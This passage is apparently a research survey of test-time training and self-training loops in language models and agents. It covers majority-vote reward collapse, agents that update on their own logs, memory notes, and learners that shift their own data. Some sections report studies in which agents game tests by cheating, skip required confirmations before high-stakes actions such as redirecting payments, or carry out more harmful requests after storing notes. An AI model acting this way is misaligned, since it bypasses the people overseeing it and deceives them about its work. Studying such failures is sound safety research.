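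The best-known version for language models is test-time reinforcement learning, which *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced for questions with a definite final answer. For each question, the model writes 64 solutions. The most common final answer becomes the label, and a solution earns a reward of 1 if it ends in that answer and 0 otherwise. The system then trains the model on 32 of the solutions with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that makes a solution more probable if its reward is above its group's average. It goes through the whole set of questions many times.

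Next-token training on faithful samples does not, on average, push the model towards any particular answer, but majority voting pushes it towards the most common answer because only that answer is rewarded.

That push is often useful. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on questions from the AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, without giving it the correct answers. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, and it also improved on other mathematics benchmarks that it had not trained on. A smaller model ended up more accurate than its own initial majority vote. However, on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

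Voting can give mostly correct rewards even when the winning answer is wrong. Suppose that 8 of 32 solutions share a wrong answer, 4 are right and the other 20 are wrong in different ways. The vote picks the wrong label, but those 20 solutions still correctly get zero reward, so 20 of the 32 rewards are correct. If most of the wrong solutions shared the winning answer, most of the rewards would be incorrect.

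### How a wrong majority takes over

*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 18 of 32 solutions give the same wrong answer, 10 are right and 4 give other wrong answers. The shared wrong answer wins the vote, so those 18 solutions earn the reward and the 10 right ones do not. After the update the wrong answer is more common, so it is more likely to win the next vote.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how fast this goes in a simplified case. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the majority answer in round $k$. If each round optimised its reward fully, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the current model, the odds of that answer would grow by a constant factor:

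$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}.$$

If the factor is 2, the wrong answer in the example rises from 56% to about 98% in five rounds, and the right answer falls from 31% to under 2%. Real training is slower because it takes only part of each step. He and colleagues prove that the model still converges to whichever answer won the first vote, whether or not that answer is correct, as long as the winner never changes and each update makes it more probable.

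*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors that come from drawing too few solutions from errors that come from a model whose most common answer is wrong. Drawing more solutions does not help with the second kind. If there are two possible answers and the model is right 40% of the time, a majority vote picks the wrong answer about 87% of the time with 31 solutions and about 98% of the time with 101.

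In one test, He and colleagues trained a small model separately on each of 25 problems, using its confidence as the reward. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether or not it was right. The other three answers changed, two for the better and one for the worse. In longer runs on about 17,000 problems, training on majority-vote answers at first kept pace with training on the correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

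*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reported that the model's self-assigned reward jumped suddenly as its accuracy on other questions collapsed. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), majority voting gave lasting gains only to models specialised in mathematics. A general model trained on science questions improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps while converging on a single output.

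A model's average score can rise even as it gets worse at many individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems across three models and two benchmarks. They classed 44.5% of problems as solvable throughout and 21.6% as having got worse, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Average scores still rose because the models became more consistent on problems they could already solve.

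The training mainly harmed the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B. It got worse on over half of the problems in one benchmark, while the stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on under 1%. On the problems that Llama ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes and almost none by the last third of training.

### Near-perfect agreement and no correct answers

In the starkest example, Wang and colleagues adapted Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general model, on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, using majority votes as labels. Almost all the labels were wrong from the start. During training, the share of solutions that agreed with the majority rose towards 1, and accuracy fell to zero.

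The model's accuracy could not fall far, since it began at 0.8%. The rise in agreement is more informative, because anyone watching only the reward would have thought the model was steadily improving. Accuracy fell much further on 1,351 mathematics questions from another benchmark, where ordinary majority-vote training took the same model from 39.5% to 10.9%.

This seems to contradict He and colleagues, who found that training on a small set of problems was safe. In their experiments, training stayed stable on sets of 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. Even when they trained on 32 problems for which the initial majority answer was nearly always wrong, the model improved on two other benchmarks.

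The results differ partly because the experiments measured improvement on different problems. In the experiment with 32 training problems, the model improved on other problems. On those 32, the labels matched the correct answers a few times early on and never after 100 steps. Wang and colleagues tested the model on the problems it was training on, where both experiments found confident wrong answers. A small training set may limit the harm to the model's performance on other problems, but it does not correct the answers that the user asked for.

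### Bringing in outside evidence

Some remedies try to use the votes better. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) gives a positive label only when the majority is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. Lin and colleagues track how often the winning answer changes between steps. They reduce the reward while the winning answer is unstable, give a small reward to common minority answers, and skip many updates once a disputed answer has become the steady winner. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 24.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 15.6% under plain voting.

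*Co-rewarding* (2025) takes the reward from a second view of the data or from a source other than the current model, which makes it harder for the model to earn reward through trivial self-agreement. These methods can delay a collapse or prevent one that starts from a close vote. But if a model makes the same mistake however the question is worded, the wrong answer will still win a large, stable majority. In the AIME 2025 case, Wang and colleagues' own method also collapsed, as did one that compares answers to rephrased questions.

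A more promising remedy is to check the answers with a tool. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) have a second language model turn each solution into a short Python program and run it. If the program's result matches the solution's final answer, the solution counts as several votes, five in their best setting. In the example with 18 wrong solutions and 10 right ones, if three of the right solutions and none of the wrong ones passed the check, the right answer would win by 22 votes to 18.

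This method beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark tested. The largest gain took a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024. A checker that didn't run code reached 18.3%, so running the code accounts for about half of that improvement. Several of the other gains were smaller than the spread between runs, though chance alone would be unlikely to favour the same method all 15 times.

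The clearest result came from logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. Majority voting lowered the model's accuracy from 52% to 49%. Checking the solutions with Z3, a program that tests whether a set of logical statements can all be true, raised it to 78.5%.

A tool breaks the loop only when its result helps decide the label. When Liao and colleagues let the model run code while it was answering and then took a plain vote, the model performed worse than it did with no tool. The results of the code had become part of the answers, and the model was still rewarded for giving the most common answer.

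Shen and colleagues use a different outside source, a set of other problems with known answers. They train a checker on these problems, giving extra weight to majority answers that are wrong and minority answers that are right, and then freeze it so that it can't change along with the model. The checker raised the share of correct rewards and the final accuracy in all nine configurations. For one small model on a set of competition problems, the share of correct rewards rose from 75% to 89%, and accuracy rose from 56.1% to 59.4%.

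Both kinds of checker make mistakes. The checker Liao and colleagues used for their main results judged only about 73% of solutions correctly, so they give verified solutions extra votes but keep the rest. With a very weak checker, the labels became less stable than under plain voting. If a model misreads the question, a program written from its solution can repeat the misreading and confirm a calculation that is correct but answers the wrong question.

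## Experiments with agents that update while they act

After the opening passage, the text streams that Luo and colleagues studied contain only the model's own words. An agent's log also contains replies from its surroundings. Let $m_t$ be the agent's message at step $t$, meaning its reasoning and its command, and let $o_t$ be the observation it receives just before. The probability of the whole log is

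$$\prod_t P(o_t \mid o_{<t}, m_{<t})\; p_W(m_t \mid o_{\le t}, m_{<t}).$$

The weights $W$ appear only in the second factor. The first factor depends on the world, so an observation can provide outside evidence that the agent is wrong, which its own sentences can't do. But the first factor also depends on the agent's earlier messages, so an agent that keeps running the same broken command keeps getting the same error message.

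Experimenters can also measure harm by the share of tasks an agent completes, which does not depend on prediction loss. Two groups used this measure in 2026. In one group's experiments, agents that trained on their own logs did slightly better than frozen ones, even without safeguards, but in the other's, some agents stopped completing any tasks.

### Updating within a single task

In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang and colleagues tested agents on ALFWorld, a set of 140 text-based household tasks with a limit of 50 actions each, and on 150 software bugs from SWE-bench Lite. The agent trains on its own messages, on observations or on progress summaries. It updates with two gradient steps after every five actions and is reset after each task, so an ALFWorld agent makes at most about ten updates per task.

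The experimenters measured how much each training text repeats earlier ones. If $V(x)$ is the set of distinct words in a text, the repetition of the $k$th training text is

$$\rho(x_k) = \max_{j<k} \frac{|V(x_k) \cap V(x_j)|}{|V(x_k) \cup V(x_j)|}.$$

If two texts each have 40 distinct words and share 30, they have 50 distinct words in total, so their overlap is 30/50, or 0.6. Repetition rose early and stayed high in failed episodes, while the agent kept producing comparatively new text in successful ones.

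One safeguard skips an update when $\rho$ exceeds 0.5. This also discards anything new in a mostly repetitive text, so Wang and colleagues prefer a method they call aTTT, which keeps the update but gives each token its own weight in the loss:

$$w = \max\!\left(w_{\min},\, \frac{1}{1+f}\right), \qquad w_{\min} = 0.05.$$

To find $f$, the method counts how often each three-token sequence containing the token occurs in the episode's earlier training texts, and uses the highest count. If an error message has appeared in nine earlier training texts, its tokens get a weight of 0.1. A new line number in the message keeps its full weight, because every three-token sequence containing it is also new.

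The table shows the percentage of ALFWorld tasks completed, with standard errors over three random seeds.

| Training text | Token weights | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen agent) | – | 1.9 ± 0.5 | 22.4 ± 0.6 | 50.7 ± 0.8 |
| Own messages | Equal | 2.1 ± 0.4 | 22.1 ± 1.1 | 53.1 ± 1.9 |
| Own messages | aTTT | 3.6 ± 1.1 | 24.3 ± 1.1 | 55.7 ± 1.4 |
| Observations | Equal | 4.3 ± 0.4 | 21.7 ± 1.3 | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
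| Observations | aTTT | 4.5 ± 1.0 | 25.0 ± 1.1 | 55.5 ± 1.3 |
| Summaries | Equal | 4.5 ± 0.5 | 25.5 ± 1.3 | 52.1 ± 0.8 |
| Summaries | aTTT | 4.8 ± 0.2 | 26.7 ± 0.6 | 54.3 ± 0.7 |

Updating with equal weights raised success by 1.3 points on average over the nine combinations of model and training text, and the worst result was a loss of 0.7 points. The aTTT weights did better than equal weights in all nine, by 2.0 points on average, although several of these differences are no larger than their standard errors. The largest gain over a frozen agent, from 50.7% to 55.7%, is about three times the standard error of the difference.

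On SWE-bench Lite, aTTT with summaries raised the share of bugs fixed from 35.6 ± 0.4% to 38.4 ± 0.6% for the 9-billion-parameter model, and from 57.8 ± 0.6% to 62.7 ± 1.0% for a 27-billion-parameter model. The second gain is about seven bugs out of 150. The comparison doesn't include a version that weights all tokens equally, so the improvement could come from updating, the token weights, or both.

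The models changed more than the success rates suggest. On failed ALFWorld episodes, the KL divergence between the agent's predictions and the base model's exceeded 2.0 late in the episode with equal-weight updates, but stayed below 0.5 with aTTT. The larger drift probably lowered success rates so little because it occurred in episodes the agent was already failing, and the reset kept it from carrying over to the next task.

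A frozen agent can get stuck too, by reading its own log. In one game, the agent had to put two bars of soap in the garbage can. The frozen agent spent its last 41 steps picking up soap and putting it back on the same countertop. The aTTT agent made the same first eight moves, then carried the soap to the can and finished in 14 steps. In games like this one, which only the aTTT agent won, the frozen agent's text became more than 80% repetitive. Wang and colleagues selected these games because updating had helped, so the games illustrate how it can help but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

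Updating more often removed most of the benefit. When the 9-billion-parameter agent trained on its own messages after every step, its success rate was 51.0 ± 2.6%, almost the same as with no updates. Putting the summaries in the prompt instead of training on them gave a success rate of 49.3%, so the gain did not come just from having a summary.

In the ALFWorld results, training on observations was not consistently better than training on messages, although the argument about mistaking one's own actions for evidence suggests it should be safer. With equal weights, observations worked better than messages for the smallest model, but worse for the 9-billion-parameter model. A stuck agent's observations may be nearly as repetitive as its messages, and the aTTT weights helped the 9-billion-parameter model most when it trained on observations.

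### Keeping the updates from task to task

Luo and colleagues let the updates accumulate. Their first test used WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent looks for a product that fits a description and is scored on what it buys. The agent, based on Qwen3-4B, went through 900 shopping episodes. After each one, it took two Adam steps on up to 16 examples, each pairing a prompt with the action that followed, and it never reset. The researchers then switched off updating and tested the agent on 150 shopping goals, counting a purchase as an exact success only if it earned the full score.

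| Condition | Exact success | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Updates off | 16.0% | 0.331 |
| Loop closed | 10.5% (SD 6.0) | 0.436 |
| Frozen copy chooses the actions | 18.0% (SD 0.9) | 0.372 |
| Updates kept only if validation score rises | 18.5% (SD 2.0) | 0.382 |

The standard deviations are over five seeds. The agent without updates is deterministic, so it has only one result. As in the text experiments, breaking the loop with a frozen copy helped, and the learner beat the closed loop in all five seeds. Its two-percentage-point lead over the agent without updates is much less certain, since it amounts to three goals out of 150.

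The closed loop had the lowest exact success but the highest average score (last column), so a developer who watched only the average score would have chosen it. Purchases that were only partly right contributed about 0.33 to its average, compared with 0.17 for the agent without updates. The closed loop may have learned to end more episodes by buying something roughly suitable. Whether it did harm in WebShop therefore depends on whether the shopper needs the exact product.

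In the fourth condition, the agent's updates went into a temporary copy while the current version did the shopping. Every 25 episodes, the copy replaced the current version only if it earned a higher average score on ten validation episodes. Only 10 of 180 batches of updates passed. The validation tasks came from the same pool as the final test and nothing prevented overlap, so the 18.5% may be slightly too high.

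The second test used ALFWorld with a much stronger agent, based on Qwen3.8-27B. The agent attempted 140 tasks from the benchmark's "seen" set and then 134 from its "unseen" set, keeping its updates throughout. Without updates, it completed 86.8% of the unseen tasks. With the loop closed, it completed none of them on two of the three seeds.

The experimenters tested two update sizes with three seeds each, and two of the three runs at each size completed none of the unseen tasks. Success rates averaged 27.6% with the smaller updates and 18.7% with the larger, so the remaining run at each size must have completed about 83% and 56% of the tasks. One closed-loop agent thus did nearly as well as a frozen one, while two others with the same settings failed completely. The long text streams were similarly uneven, with a few sequences causing most of the late damage.

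Luo and colleagues multiplied each weight change by 8 or 16 after clipping it, which made the updates very large. They did no closed-loop run with updates of normal size and had no condition in which a frozen copy chose the actions. The experiment shows that retained updates on an agent's own actions can destroy its ability to do tasks, but not how much of the failure came from feedback and how much from the size of the weight changes.

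Checking the updates prevented the collapse. Every 25 tasks, and once more between the two sets, the current agent and the updated copy each attempted 20 validation tasks, and the copy replaced the current agent only if it completed more. With these checks, success on the unseen tasks was 91.0% with the smaller updates and 90.0% with the larger. Over all 274 tasks, the gain over a frozen agent was under two points, too small to establish with three seeds. The 12 checks, at 40 attempts each, also added 480 validation attempts to the stream of 274 tasks.

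### Why the results differ

| | Wang and colleagues | Luo and colleagues, WebShop | Luo and colleagues, ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | After each task | Never | Never |
| Updates build up over | One task | 900 episodes | 274 tasks |
| Training target | Latest message, observation or summary | Own actions | Own actions |
| Step size | Learning rate $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | Learning rate $10^{-5}$ | Weight change × 8 or × 16 |
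| Success measured | During updating | After updating ends | Before each task's update |

The most obvious difference is how many times an updated model generated the text it was trained on next. This happened at most about ten times in a household task and 900 times in WebShop. In the text streams, too, the first eight or so updates on generated text did little visible harm.

Total movement of the weights is a less likely explanation. Multiplying the number of gradient steps by the learning rate gives 0.010 for a full household task and 0.018 for the whole WebShop run. The comparison is crude because the models and adapters differ, but the two totals are close, while the number of feedback rounds differs by a factor of 90.

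Training on self-generated text does not by itself cause the failure either, since agents that trained on their own messages and then reset did no worse than frozen ones. *TT-SI* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example. When its 1.5-billion-parameter agent is unsure which tool to call, it generates a similar request with an answer, trains on that one example, answers the real request and restores its original weights. Average accuracy on four tool-use benchmarks rose from 54.7% to 60.1%. Because the agent resets after each request, no update affects a later training example.

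Resets can help for a second reason, unrelated to self-generated targets. In *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot that pushes objects towards a goal. Its world model predicts the result of each possible movement, and a planner picks the movement whose predicted result is closest to the goal. After every movement, the model trains on what actually happened, so the simulator supplies every target.

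With frozen weights, the robot succeeded 48.7% of the time with a familiar shape and 24.7% with an unfamiliar one. A learner that updated after every movement and reset after each episode raised these figures to 84.0% and 48.7%. Without the resets, it lost 10.2 points on the familiar shape and 12.2 on the unfamiliar one over 150 episodes. Part of the model's error was specific to each episode, and the corrections needed in consecutive episodes were almost unrelated.

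Some of the damage in the ALFWorld stream could have come from weights that fitted the last task and not the current one. The WebShop experiment provides better evidence about feedback because the frozen copy isolates its effect.

Keeping updates can still be worthwhile if they come from varied experience. Niu and colleagues added a second, slower learner that trains after each episode on a random selection from all past episodes and never resets. After it had learned from 100 episodes, the success rate with the unfamiliar shape reached 77.3%. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) also carries its weights, optimiser state and a store of past observations from one episode to the next. A language agent that mixed old tasks into its updates might avoid some of the collapse, though it would still be training on its own choices if the old logs were full of its own actions.

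### Checking an update against what happens next

A robot cannot easily attempt 20 validation tasks every time it learns something. *VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the robot's next few observations instead. The policy takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements. During use, only a small set of prompt vectors can change. These are adjustable numbers that the policy reads along with the image and instruction, and they serve as fast weights. The training task is to predict a numerical description of what the camera will show eight steps later.

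The system proposes an update when the policy's attention shifts abruptly, as it often does when the gripper touches an object. It applies the update to a copy of the prompt vectors while the old ones continue to control the robot. It then compares the two sets on the next four predictions. The new vectors replace the old ones only if they do better on average in the parts of the image the policy attended to, do no worse over the whole image, and win at least three of the four comparisons.

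In one version of the policy, a simulated WidowX robot arm completed 67.5% of its tasks both with no updates and with an update at every opportunity. It completed 67.3% when the system kept every proposed update, and 69.0% when the system kept only the 19.4% that passed the check. The improvement seems to come from the check, and not only from making fewer updates.

The effect is small, however. In the full system, updating with the check raised success on WidowX from 70.7% to 71.2%. On another simulated robot, it improved three of four versions by 0.3 to 1.1 points and worsened the fourth by 0.6. Ji and colleagues did not use matched random numbers for the runs they compared, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

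Keeping the old vectors in control during the check removes one source of bias. If the new vectors controlled the robot, they could pass by causing movements that were easy to predict. However, the check only measures how well the new vectors predict data from $D(W_{\text{old}})$, the distribution that arises under the old vectors. After the switch, the robot will encounter data from $D(W_{\text{new}})$, which the check never samples.

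Even the observations from the old vectors are not fully independent data. Physics determines the result of each movement, but the robot's own policy chose the movement. The test observations also come from the same episode as the proposal, only moments later. Suppose the gripper is jammed against the edge of a table. The next four comparisons will all show a jammed gripper, so an update that learned to predict no movement will pass. The check can reject an update that fits one moment by accident, but it has trouble rejecting one that fits a situation the robot's own behaviour is prolonging.

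*Test-Time Training for Visual Foresight Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead filters its training data by how much the policy's sampled actions vary. The policy samples several possible actions at each step, and the system trains on the predicted and actual images only when those actions vary little compared with those at recent steps. This excludes steps where the policy is unsure, but it can still include steps where the policy confidently repeats a mistake.

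### Agents that store experience as notes

Many agents learn from experience by writing notes about past tasks, which software adds to the context of later tasks. Each note affects what the agent does, and the agent bases its next note on what it did. This can create a loop similar to the one in test-time training, but with saved text instead of retained updates.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues reported in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (April 2026) that such notes made agents less safe even when every stored task was harmless. They gave agents ordinary web or household tasks, stored the lessons as notes, and then tested the agents on harmful requests. On all three benchmarks, all seven language models carried out more of these requests when they had the notes. Of 100 harmful browser tasks, the number carried out rose from 37 to 50 for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 for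 Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smallest increases, on another benchmark, were under two percentage points.

Longer prompts do not explain the result. When the experimenters replaced the notes with extra instructions of about the same length, GPT-4o carried out 38 of the 100 browser tasks, compared with 51 when it had notes from an agent that kept adding to them. Retrieving more notes at a time made the agents even less safe.

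Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to what the notes contain. Lessons from completed tasks describe how to proceed and almost never when to stop, so they make an agent more likely to act. Part of the measured loss of safety also comes from the agent becoming more competent. Annotators examined cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In some, the notes had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output, allowing it to complete a task that formatting errors had previously blocked. This was the main cause in 39% of the household cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in only 9% of its browser cases.

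Feedback seems to play a smaller role here than in the experiments with weights. Most of the harm appears to come from reading the notes, and only a little from notes shaping later notes. Safety fell about as much in agents that used a fixed set of notes as in agents that kept writing new ones. In the household tests of agents that kept writing, safety fell mostly early on and then levelled off. In one run of more than 800 steps, the share of unsafe responses kept rising, but only from about 52% to just over 55%.

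Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a much larger drop in a coding agent. After three rounds of storing strategies from software tasks, the agent refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%, and successfully carried out 20.6%, up from 0.6%. They also gave agents handwritten histories in which one kind of response had earned good ratings. Several leading models repeated that kind of response in situations where it did harm. In one example, an agent with a record of successfully calming patients told someone who had been shot to take deep breaths.

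Changing a model's weights can also make it less safe. Shao and colleagues trained two models for 200 steps on coding problems the models set for themselves, and both models' safety scores on harmful requests declined during training. The decline did not require harmful training problems. An agent that trained on its own logs could plausibly change in the same way, and neither its prediction loss nor its success on ordinary tasks would reveal the change.

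The newest models have the same weakness with notes. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users tell an agent during minor coding chores that it did not need to keep asking for confirmation. The agent wrote itself a note, which the experimenters loaded into a new session with a high-stakes task, such as changing where a large payment would go. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the necessary check less than 1% of the time when it had no notes, and 66% to 81% of the time when it had them, depending on the type of task. With notes, Claude Opus 4.7 did so 35% to 58% of the time.

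The error can enter when the agent writes the note or when it uses the note. A judge model rated 93% of the notes as broader than what the user had said. A typical note recorded a general wish not to be asked, when the user had given permission for only one clean-up. But these two models also acted without checking in 10% to 60% of cases when given the original conversation instead of a note, so an accurate record is not enough to prevent the problem. Liang and colleagues chose the later tasks so that the earlier permission would not apply. Their figures therefore measure how agents behave when a note does not fit, and ordinary use would contain fewer such cases.

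Another of their experiments resembles the case of the coding agent with a failing test. Over ten sessions, agents repaired outdated tests, which was the right thing to do, and kept a note on how to do it. They then faced problems whose tests contradicted the specification, so they could pass only by cheating. The notes raised the cheating rate of Claude Opus 4.8 from 29% to 74%, but had little effect on Claude Fable 5.

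A developer can read notes and delete the bad ones, which is an advantage over weight updates. But reading them may not be enough to tell which are dangerous. In the experiments on skipped confirmation, how broad a note looked did not consistently predict how often it led to unsafe actions. When Zhao and colleagues added examples of refusals to an agent's memory, it carried out fewer harmful requests but also fewer harmless ones.

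## Tests of whether learners change their data to lower their loss

Drift is enough to explain most of the failures described so far, but none of those experiments tested whether a learner can come to favour an output because it makes later inputs easier to predict.

Drifting and seeking lead to different behaviour when an output makes later inputs easier but raises the current loss. A learner that only fits its current data will avoid that output, so a learner that adopts it must somehow be getting credit for the later benefit. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built two small tests on this idea in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* and tried the same learners on a simulated news site.

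### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

A learner causes auto-induced distributional shift when its own behaviour changes its inputs. A system that warns drivers of collisions does this by design, since drivers who heed the warnings crash less often. If a program that predicts car crashes has learned from summer data and then meets snowy roads, its inputs have also shifted, but the program did not cause the shift. Auto-induced shift is a problem when a system improves its score this way and nobody intended it to. For example, a news recommender could predict clicks more accurately after driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

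An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. The incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would adopt the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

In a complicated system, a learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive just because the behaviour is hard to learn. Krueger and colleagues therefore made their tests simple enough that any revealed incentive should be visible in the learner's behaviour.

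### A prediction that pays off one step later

The first test has no input. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers have a mean of zero, so predicting zero for both gives the lowest expected loss at that step. The variance of $y_1$ depends on a state $s$, which the learner's previous prediction of $y_2$ has set:

$$y_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, s_t\sigma^2), \qquad y_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 1), \qquad s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat{y}_2 > 0.5 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

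Predicting more than 0.5 for $y_2$ removes all the randomness from $y_1$ at the next step. Suppose a learner always predicts zero for $y_1$ and $c$ for $y_2$. Its average loss is $1 + c^2 + \sigma^2$ if $c$ is at most 0.5, and $1 + c^2$ if $c$ is higher. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the average loss per step is 2 when the learner predicts zero for $y_2$ and about 1.25 when it predicts just above 0.5. The incentive to predict above 0.5 exists whenever $\sigma^2$ exceeds 0.25.

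Gradient descent does not find this, because each step treats the state as fixed and only moves $\hat{y}_2$ towards zero. The reduction in loss comes one step later, and that step's gradient does not link it to the earlier prediction of $y_2$. Learners trained with plain gradient descent passed the test, almost never revealing the incentive.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training, without changing the loss. Population-based training runs many learners in parallel. Every $T$ steps, it replaces the weights and settings (here, the learning rate) of the worst-scoring 20% with copies from the best-scoring 20%, then randomly perturbs the settings. Each learner's score was its loss at the last step of the interval. Learners in large populations often failed the test. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals.

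Noise makes some learners' predictions high enough for the outer loop to select. If each step moves $\hat{y}_2$ a tenth of the way towards its target, the prediction fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23 and is above 0.5 roughly 1.5% of the time. A population of 1,000 then has about 15 learners above 0.5, while a population of ten usually has none. These learners have little error on $y_1$ at the next step, so they tend to score well, and their copies inherit the high prediction. Gradient descent keeps pulling the prediction back towards zero, so the outer loop has to select often to keep it high. This would explain the effects of both population size and interval.

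Lukas Finnveden had predicted this kind of result in the debate over Predict-O-Matic. It occurs without any learner in the population modeling its own influence.

### Playing against one's previous move

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the agent plays against its own previous move.

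| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent half a point more in the current round, whatever it did in the last one, but lowers its score in the next round by one point. An agent that always defects therefore averages −1/2 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0.

The inner loop was REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method, and it gave no weight to future rewards. Agents trained this way should defect, and they did when there was no outer loop. When the outer loop was population-based training with a large population, they often cooperated, even though the inner loop still gave no weight to future rewards.

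The outer loop doesn't need to look further ahead to produce cooperation, which appeared even when it acted after every round and scored only that round. Krueger and colleagues show how this can happen using an example of five agents that all cooperate and have no inner loop. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over a second agent. In the next round the first defector earns −1/2, because it defected in the previous round, and the round after that the second one does too. The three cooperators still earn 0. If the example continues under the same rule, copies of cooperators replace both defectors within a few more rounds.

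A single round's score was enough because it depends on what the agent did earlier, and an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round. In two further experiments, Krueger and colleagues separated this effect from looking ahead.

In one experiment, the outer loop was a second copy of REINFORCE that maximised the total reward over the last $T$ rounds. Cooperation now appeared only when $T$ was greater than one, so maximising reward over more than one round can also reveal the incentive.

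The other experiment had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate, again with no weight on the future. If both previous moves were equally common, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But an agent tends to repeat its last move, so it mostly defects after defecting, which gets a reward of −1/2, and cooperates after cooperating, which gets a reward of 0. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time, with both estimates near −0.07.

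This last result depends on how the agents were initialised. The experimenters gave each agent one artificial memory of defecting and receiving a reward of −1/2, and set its first "previous move" to cooperation. Without this initialisation, the agents always learned to defect. Still, the result shows that an algorithm whose objective ignores future rewards can learn a behaviour that is rewarded only later. Next-token training does not estimate the value of its outputs in this way, so the finding does not transfer directly to test-time training.

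### Rotating learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which runs $N$ learners in $N$ copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy at each step. A learner that predicts above 0.5, or cooperates, is penalized itself, but the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. If $N$ is larger than the interval $T$, the outer loop scores each learner before that learner returns to a copy.

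In both unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, and it stopped the Q-learning agents from settling on cooperation. The exception was a population of ten with an interval of one round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The method assumes that the copies of the environment do not influence one another, which would not hold for agents that publish to the same repository or forum.

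### A simulated news site

The third experiment has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network chooses the article for the top position, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. The network learns by gradient descent to predict the click.

The simulation has two built-in feedback effects. Users become more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interests them, and seeing an article raises their interest in that type of article. The user population therefore shifts under any recommender, and usually consists of a single type of user after a few hundred steps. The experiment tests only whether an outer loop makes the shift larger or faster.

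Krueger and colleagues ran 20 recommenders with and without population-based training, which selected for accuracy every ten steps. They repeated this in 20 trials with matched random seeds. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and the interests changed more overall.

Faster learning could explain part of this, since a recommender that finds popular articles sooner will also affect its users sooner. When recommenders were compared at the same accuracy to control for this, those with the outer loop caused less shift than those without it below 60% accuracy, and more above 60%. This suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive. The control is imperfect, however, because a more uniform audience is easier to predict, so the shift itself affects accuracy. The results held only when the user types started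 out about equally common and users came and went faster than their interests changed.

Context swapping had no significant effect on the shift here under population-based training, and without the outer loop it mainly made learning worse. The 20 environments begin with the same users but diverge, so what works in one may not work in the next. Krueger and colleagues concluded that the method does not suit such an environment. The same problem may arise with a deployed language model, whose users and repositories differ from the start.

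### Rewarding an agent for predictable inputs

In the unit tests, the incentive was an accident of how the outer loop kept score. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built it in on purpose. Their agent fits a density model, which assigns a probability to each possible state of its surroundings, to the states it has seen so far in the episode. Its reward for reaching a new state $s_t$ is

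$$r_t = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t),$$

where $\theta_{t-1}$ is the density model before it has trained on $s_t$. The agent then adds $s_t$ to the data and refits the model.

This reward is the negative of the kind of loss that the outer loop of TTT-E2E minimises, but SMiRL computes it on states that the agent's own actions bring about rather than on existing documents. The agent can raise its reward by moving to familiar states, or by making its density model assign higher probability to the states it will visit later.

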